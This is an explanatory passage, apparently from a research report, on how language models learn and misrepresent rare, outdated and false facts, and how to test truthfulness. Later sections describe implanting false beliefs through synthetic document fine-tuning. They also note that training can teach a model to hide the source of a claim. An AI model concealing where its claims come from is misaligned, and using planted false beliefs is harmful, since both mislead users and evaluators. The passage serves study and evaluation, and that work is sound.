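A model can fail to produce true claims even without a filter. As described earlier, GPT-J often produced a word that appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. For example, it gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19. In the group of failures where the right answer was rarest, Kang and Choi found that the right answer appeared in about 1% of the documents that mention the subject, while the word GPT-J produced appeared in 26% of them on average.

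Fine-tuned models, like larger ones, were more accurate overall but still did worse on rare facts than on common ones, even when tested on facts they had just been trained on. Kang and Choi then removed up to half of the fine-tuning examples, starting with those whose answers appeared most often with their subjects. GPT-J learned more of the rare facts that remained but fewer of the common ones, and it did no better on rare facts outside the fine-tuning set.

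*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant training documents, meaning those that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate the support for each fact, because only a third of a sample of 300 relevant documents contained enough information to answer the question.

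People who could see the relevant text did best on the rarest questions, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had made the first model accurate. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had also done badly on those.

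Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's results and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rarely mentioned facts. Adding another corpus seemed unlikely to help much, because largely the same facts were common in all five corpora they examined.

Rarity also affects how well models recognize falsehoods. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4's ability to identify incorrect statements fell by 21% on statements to which language models assign low probability.

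### Rare facts in recent models

That extrapolation now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

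Facts from rarely viewed pages were almost as likely to be encoded as facts from popular ones, but much harder to recall. The table compares the fifth of pages with the most views and the fifth with the fewest, for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning first (share of encoded facts) | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled after reasoning (share of encoded facts) | about 96% | about 83% |

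A model can therefore give a true claim a high probability in one context and a low one in another. It may also recognize an answer that it can't produce. Models did worse on questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia mentions two things, but not when the questions were multiple choice.

Page views are only a rough measure of rarity in a corpus, since other websites may repeat the contents of a page that few people read. Wikipedia also leaves out many obscure facts, so these results don't show how models handle a claim that appears in only one document.

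### Facts that appear once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze such claims mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. If a person's birthday is missing from the corpus, nothing in the text distinguishes the true date from the other 364, so a guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

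The share of facts that appear only once in the corpus indicates how often a model will be asked about facts the corpus never mentions. If the examples are shuffled, each is equally likely to come last, and the last one introduces a new person only if that person appears nowhere else. So if 20% of the examples are about people who appear only once, the last example has a 20% chance of introducing someone new, and about 20% of further questions drawn in the same way will be about people the corpus never mentions. A model may well have correctly memorized the facts that do appear once.

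With a probability of at least 99%, the share of answers that are false satisfies:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples whose question appears once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20% and δ is 0, the minimum error rate is 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with 100 million. As N grows, this minimum approaches 20% minus the small term 2/m.

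For birthdays, δ depends on the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives these answers and how often they occur in the kind of text it was trained on. Suppose that the text always gives a date, and a model answers correctly for 80% of people and "I don't know" for the rest. All its probability goes to answers above the threshold, but those answers occur in the text only 80% of the time, so δ is 0.2. The bound then falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors. Next-word training pushes δ towards 0, because a model with a larger δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The bound therefore matters mainly for models that have had no further training.

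The proof also assumes that every claim in the corpus is true. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when some are false. If a corpus gives two people's birthdays once each and one date is wrong, neither agreement nor next-word training can reveal which.

Many real facts aren't arbitrary. GPT-J incorrectly gave Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the place where Yutaka Abe died, but its answer was at least a city in Japan, perhaps because of his name. The error rate also depends on what people ask. The theorem assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training examples, so users who ask mostly about famous people should see fewer errors.

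*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theorem, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* separates the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the claim about how many it must make. The most general form of the earlier bound is uninformative once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen claims. Kalai and Vempala need an additional assumption about the probabilities of facts to remove this limit.

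Calderon and colleagues found that the models they tested had encoded most of the facts that the models failed to recall, which suggests a different cause for many errors. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different facts. Better recall can help with a Wikipedia fact that a model has encoded, but not with a birthday that was never in its training text.

### Facts that have changed

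A true claim can also be rare because it only recently became true. Suppose 100 documents a year name a company's chief executive. The previous one served for ten years and the current one has served for two, so 1,000 documents name the previous one and 200 name the current one. If nothing else in the text helps to predict the name, next-word training pushes the probability the model gives the current chief executive's name towards 17%. The two names won't appear equally often until the current chief executive has also served for ten years.

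Every document in this example was correct when its author wrote it, and no author copied from another. A count can therefore go out of date even when its sources are independent and accurate. Truth discovery could make this problem worse, because the first websites to report the change would disagree with the majority, which would lower their estimated accuracy.

Marking each page with its date could help in the same way as marking its source, but a question such as "Who runs the company?" contains no date, so the model may still give the older name.

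The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists time-dependent knowledge among the areas where language models persistently fail, and describes these failures as poorly characterized.

### Corrections and discoveries

A correction also starts out less common in text than the claim it replaces. A 2015 survey of truth discovery gave 29,029 feet as the correct height of Mount Everest. In December 2020, China and Nepal announced a new figure of 8,848.86 metres, or about 29,032 feet, but decades of earlier text give the old one.

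A discovery may contradict a shared theory rather than an old measurement. In the early 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was usually responsible. Suppose that 50 textbooks gave the old explanation and one paper gave the new one. If all 51 were independent and right 60% of the time, the odds would be over 400 million to one against the paper. If the textbooks all relied on one earlier authority, the odds would be even. So even a model that detected all the copying would have to evaluate the experiments to decide between the two explanations, and it can't do that by counting sources.

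In the experiments with invented newspapers, models favoured sources that agreed with the rest of their training text. Such a model might also learn less from a journal that often publishes findings before others accept them.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models retain less common accounts. They wrote 1,094 questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The pages came from text that a common quality filter would remove, but independent sources had to support both answers. Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one to 45.3%.

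Models were more likely to give both answers when more pages in the researchers' corpus supported the less common one. The likelihood was 15 percentage points higher when that support was one standard deviation higher. More support for the more common answer was mainly associated with giving one answer instead of none. These are correlations, and the corpus only approximates each model's training data.

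When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned before answering, the share of questions to which it gave both answers rose by 14 percentage points. But Pan and colleagues describe two cases in which a model that reasoned first treated one answer as the consensus and left out the other.

The results suggest that models tend to leave out less common answers. They don't show how often a correct minority answer loses to a mistaken majority one, because the test doesn't establish which answer is true. A model can also leave out an answer without judging it false. On questions about consumer products, models gave both answers only 6.2% of the time on average, but some of the disagreement between pages may come from prices that changed over time.

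### Remedies and the information they add

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has encoded, but it adds no information from outside the model. Abstaining adds no facts either, although someone has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score for answering with 95% confidence is then half a point, while the expected score for guessing a birthday at random is about −9.

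When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, a random guess has a slightly positive expected score, so training a model to do well on such tests rewards guessing. Abstaining can keep a model from inventing a birthday, but it doesn't supply the true one. It also does little to prevent errors when the model is confident in a popular misconception or in an outdated claim that most of its training text repeats. Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy requires questions with known answers.

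Retrieval adds documents to the prompt from a collection that someone has chosen. Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models, a family that includes GPT-J, three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. This improved accuracy at every level of rarity, most of all on rare facts, even though the search was slightly worse at finding paragraphs about them. Retrieval can also help with facts that have changed by supplying text newer than the training corpus, but searching the open web brings back the problem of data voids.

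Using trusted reference data adds a judgement about which claims are correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating altogether by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be far less useful than a language model.

A developer can also use a database to check claims before training. Suppose an accurate database covers half of the 2,200 claims that appear once in the filter example, with the same mix of true and false. The developer could remove 150 false claims without losing any true ones, which would lower the false share of the corpus from 5% to 3.6%. The other 1,100 claims would still have no second source. In practice the coverage would probably be lower, since databases are most likely to lack the claims that few people write about.

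## Testing whether a model rejects false claims

A model can often score well on an ordinary list of test claims just by accepting familiar claims and rejecting unfamiliar ones. This works because most of the true claims appear in many documents, while many of the false ones were invented for the test and rarely appear in the training text.

Suppose a test has 500 true claims, of which 460 are common in the corpus, and 500 false claims, of which 40 are common. A program that labels every common claim true and every rare claim false gets 460 of each right, a score of 92%. A model that judged truth correctly 92% of the time, however common the claim, would get the same score. Distinguishing the two requires common false claims and rare true ones, and this test has only 80 of those.

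### Varying four factors

A better test varies four properties of each claim separately: whether it is true, how common it is in the corpus, whether the error is random or coherent if it is false, and whether the corpus documents that state it are formal or casual. The third property applies only to false claims, so there are 12 groups of claims rather than 16.

The false claim that goldfish remember things for only three seconds is common and stands alone, rather than being part of a larger false story. A wrong birth year for a minor painter on a single web page also stands alone, but it is rare. The claim that the moon landing photographs were staged is a common part of a larger false story, and the claim that a particular lighting technician confessed to staging them is a rare part of it.

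The table shows invented results for a model asked whether each claim is true. The percentages are the shares of claims it accepts, which should be 100% for true claims and 0% for false ones. The second column shows how many claims of each kind are in the ordinary test above, with half from formal sources and half from casual ones:

| Claims | Number in ordinary test | Accepted, formal sources | Accepted, casual sources |
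|---|---|---|---|
| True, common | 460 | 98% | 94% |
| True, rare | 40 | 35% | 15% |
| False, common, random error | 20 | 75% | 55% |
| False, common, coherent error | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| False, rare, random error | 440 | 6% | 2% |
| False, rare, coherent error | 20 | 30% | 10% |

This model scores 90% on the ordinary test, but it accepts 29 of the 40 common falsehoods and rejects 30 of the 40 rare truths. If true and false claims each made up half the score, with every row weighted equally within each half, the model would score 59% and the program that only counts would score 50%.

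Comparing groups of claims that differ in only one factor shows what causes the model to accept them. Averaged over style, the model accepts 96% of common true claims and 25% of rare true ones, a difference of 71 percentage points. Being true raises acceptance by only about 24 points among common claims and 13 among rare ones. Acceptance therefore depends much more on how common a claim is than on whether it is true.

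The model accepts coherent errors about 15 percentage points more often than random ones. The gap is about the same for claims that rarely appear in its training text, so acceptance probably depends on how well a claim fits the rest of the false story. A formal style raises acceptance of both true and false claims by 20 points in most rows, but by less where acceptance is already close to 0% or 100%.

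A model that rejected common falsehoods but also rejected rare truths might not know the rare facts. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and counting it separately, would help to check this. Each group also needs enough claims to give a reasonably precise percentage. For a percentage near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 claims and about 22 points with 20.

### Running the test

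The tester should choose the claims before training begins and check them against outside evidence. A tester who chooses them after seeing a model's answers can easily pick claims that suit a theory, even by accident. Choosing early also lets the developer remove copies of the test questions from the training text.

The next step is to count how often each claim appears in the corpus, in any wording, and how often its main rival claim appears. A false claim that appears 50 times could be the majority view on an obscure subject or a tiny minority view on a popular one. Searching for documents that mention both the subject and the answer isn't enough, because many of them don't contain the claim. Counting also requires access to the corpus, which testers don't have for most commercial models, so they would have to use a public corpus or a rough measure such as page views.

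If the developer uses some claims to fine-tune the model, train a probe or set a threshold, the test claims should come from different topics. Splitting the claims at random would put some claims about a faked moon landing in each part. The model could then learn from the first part that this story is false and do well on the second without learning anything about other false stories.

The test questions should use new wording, and some should ask about consequences of the claim. For the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, a tester could ask which city a new ambassador to Australia would normally work in. A model that has only memorized a sentence about Sydney may still answer Canberra. But a wrong answer could also mean that the model can't make the inference, so the tester should also ask similar questions about countries whose capitals the model reliably names. If the tester compares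 probabilities instead of answers, the probabilities of all the possible wrong answers should be added together, as in Krestnikov's summed share.

Finally, the tester should report how many true claims the model rejects as well as how many false ones it accepts, because a model that rejects everything accepts no false claims. In the invented example, both error rates are about 10% on the ordinary test, so the tester would see the problem only by reporting them separately for each group.

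Even with this procedure, researchers cannot assign real claims to groups at random. Rare truths concern different subjects from common ones and may be harder for reasons other than their rarity. Several recent tests avoid this problem by using invented facts.

### Conflicting sources in the SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), tested whether models act on differences between sources. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unattributed, conspiratorial text. In one example, an agency's annual budget is $11 billion in the encyclopedia entry and $9.5 billion in a short story. Each document came with a web address or other source label, and they told the models being tested to ignore untrustworthy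 sources.

There were three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the model should have declined to answer. In the second, a trustworthy document contradicted it. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary using both. The table shows how often models failed when the untrustworthy document was the unattributed one and, in the second and third tasks, the other was from *Britannica*:

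| Model | Only the bad source has an answer | The two sources conflict | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

No model was consistently right when sources conflicted. The reasoning models came close with some pairs, but o3 failed 27.7% of the time when the trustworthy source was Wikipedia instead of *Britannica*. Larger Gemma and Llama models did not do clearly better than smaller ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

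The first two columns show that models usually chose the better source when they had a choice, so they could tell the sources apart, but they still repeated the bad source when it was the only one with an answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman also found that all the models could identify the more reliable sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a warning that fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant program that only the fan fiction mentioned.

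They repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable website, after inserting conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 150 pairs, and it failed on 24.0%. The failure rate includes "I don't know" answers as well as answers that matched the unreliable website. Gemini answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it apparently gave the unreliable website's answer only rarely.

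The SMeL Test used invented facts, so the models could not answer from memory. It therefore isolates how they use sources in a prompt. Their preferences among sources presumably come from training, but the test can't show whether a model learned less from unreliable sources during training. It also doesn't measure how models handle common falsehoods, because every claim was new to them.

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, explains why an answer can follow its source and still be wrong. If a passage names the previous holder of an office, a model that repeats the name when asked who holds the office today is faithful to the passage but wrong. Huang suggests testing with correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer, to distinguish models that judge a passage well from those that merely respond to it.

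### Consistency across neighbouring facts

A test of what a model learned in training must use facts the model already knows. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several other simulated agents named Jacob Palis.

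Xu and colleagues propose that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. They collected 2,000 facts with an average of 7.8 related questions each, and combined a model's answers into a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m related questions correctly. The power 1/m stops the score from shrinking just because there are more questions. If the model always gets the main question right and gets four related ones right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is 0.36^(1/4), or 0.77. If it never got one of the related questions right, the score would be 0, however well it did on the others.

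To test the score, they took facts that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35% with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. The table shows accuracy after a single piece of interference from simulated agents, who either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about a rival answer:

| Model | High-scoring facts | Low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.0% | 74.0% |
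| Qwen3 30B | 82.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 88.1% | 77.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 81.3% | 71.4% |

Answers with higher scores were more likely to stay the same under pressure, though many still changed. Asking the models to reconsider their answers usually helped. Asking them to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects and sometimes made results worse.

Newly learned facts can also be fragile under the same interference. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 100 facts it had not known. After training on reworded questions and answers, it got 92.4% right when asked plainly but only 30.9% under interference. Further training to give the same answer regardless of the text before the question raised accuracy under interference to 60.6%. Testing with only direct questions would have missed nearly all of this difference.

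Neighbourhood consistency tests what a model has learned more directly than the SMeL Test does, but it covers only true facts that the model already gets right, so it doesn't show whether the model rejects falsehoods. A model trained on a detailed conspiracy theory could answer related questions just as consistently, although those answers would count as wrong because the score depends on an answer key. Xu and colleagues also warn that models often know obscure subjects only as isolated facts, so a developer who relied on the score might neglect rare truths. A model that resists misleading context might also resist correction when it is wrong.

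### Implanting false claims

Researchers can test learning directly by adding false claims to a model's training text and measuring what changes. A common method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. They say a model believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true.

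Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. The false facts were of four kinds: events after the model's original training data ended, earlier events that the data might have covered, subtle technical errors, and obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

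Most of the tests checked whether a model applied a false belief from its training to related tasks. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the model was told that its training had included something false, was asked to find errors in a text that stated the claim, or faced a second model that argued against the claim for four turns.

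Most of the implanted beliefs passed these tests, but beliefs in obvious falsehoods were weaker. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model that uses a false claim in one setting may therefore still reject it in another. Longer reasoning made little difference in tests on another model, Qwen3 32B.

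When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about consequences. Belief typically emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and adding more increased it most for the obvious falsehoods.

The probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training predicted how successfully the false claim was implanted, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). So models resist some false claims, mainly those that fit badly with what they have already learned. If the rest of the corpus is wrong about a subject, models could resist true claims for the same reason.

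Changing how credible the documents looked, by replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones or by removing them all, made no clear difference. This is compatible with the experiments in which models learned more from sources that agreed with the rest of their training text, because that text showed which sources tended to be right. Here all the documents supported the same claim, so they gave the model no evidence of which sources were reliable.

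Probes gave less conclusive evidence than behaviour. Standard truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, but they did the same for claims the model had merely been told were true in a prompt, and the model abandoned those claims when challenged. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false facts, but none of the false facts about events after the original training data ended.

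### Warnings and side effects

Training a model on a document can have the opposite effect from putting the document in its prompt. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that made false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that the claims were false. Their main model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, acted on the false claims 2.5% of the time before this training and 88.6% afterward. When the training documents didn't include the warnings, the figure was 92.4%. But models recognized the claims as false when the documents with warnings were in the prompt.

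The Ars Technica article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) reports that presenting the documents as coming from an unreliable source also did not stop models from believing the false claims. Adding specific corrections, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced the rate of belief to 39.9%. A good result on the SMeL Test is therefore poor evidence that a model would reject the same text in training. However, these experiments fine-tuned models on a few invented stories, and original training may differ.

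A model may also be following an instruction rather than acting on something it has learned. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the researchers put a false claim in the prompt and counted an answer as belief only if the model used the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. Rewarding a model for this during training raised its scores, but the researchers warn that it also makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide where the claim came from.

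Training on false documents can also damage a model's judgement about unrelated subjects. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional. They compared the average probability the models assigned to "real" for things that exist, such as penicillin, with the average for names they had made up, such as a drug called tavoxidine. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on documents about other invented things reduced the gap from 87.4 to 31.4 percentage points. The probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

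A truth probe on the same model also showed a smaller gap, mostly because the probe's average probability that real things exist fell from 76% to 60%. The average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. On the other measure, the gap shrank because the model accepted made-up things too readily. A test needs unrelated true and false claims to detect both problems.

Slocum and colleagues implanted only false facts in their main behavioural tests, so those tests can't show whether models believe obvious falsehoods less because they are false or because they are implausible. A fuller version could use surprising truths that the model hasn't yet learned and match each with an equally surprising falsehood. The researchers would assign the claims at random to few or many documents, in formal or casual style, and make some of the false ones follow a common story. If the model resisted the truths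 as strongly as the falsehoods, it would be resisting unfamiliar claims in general.
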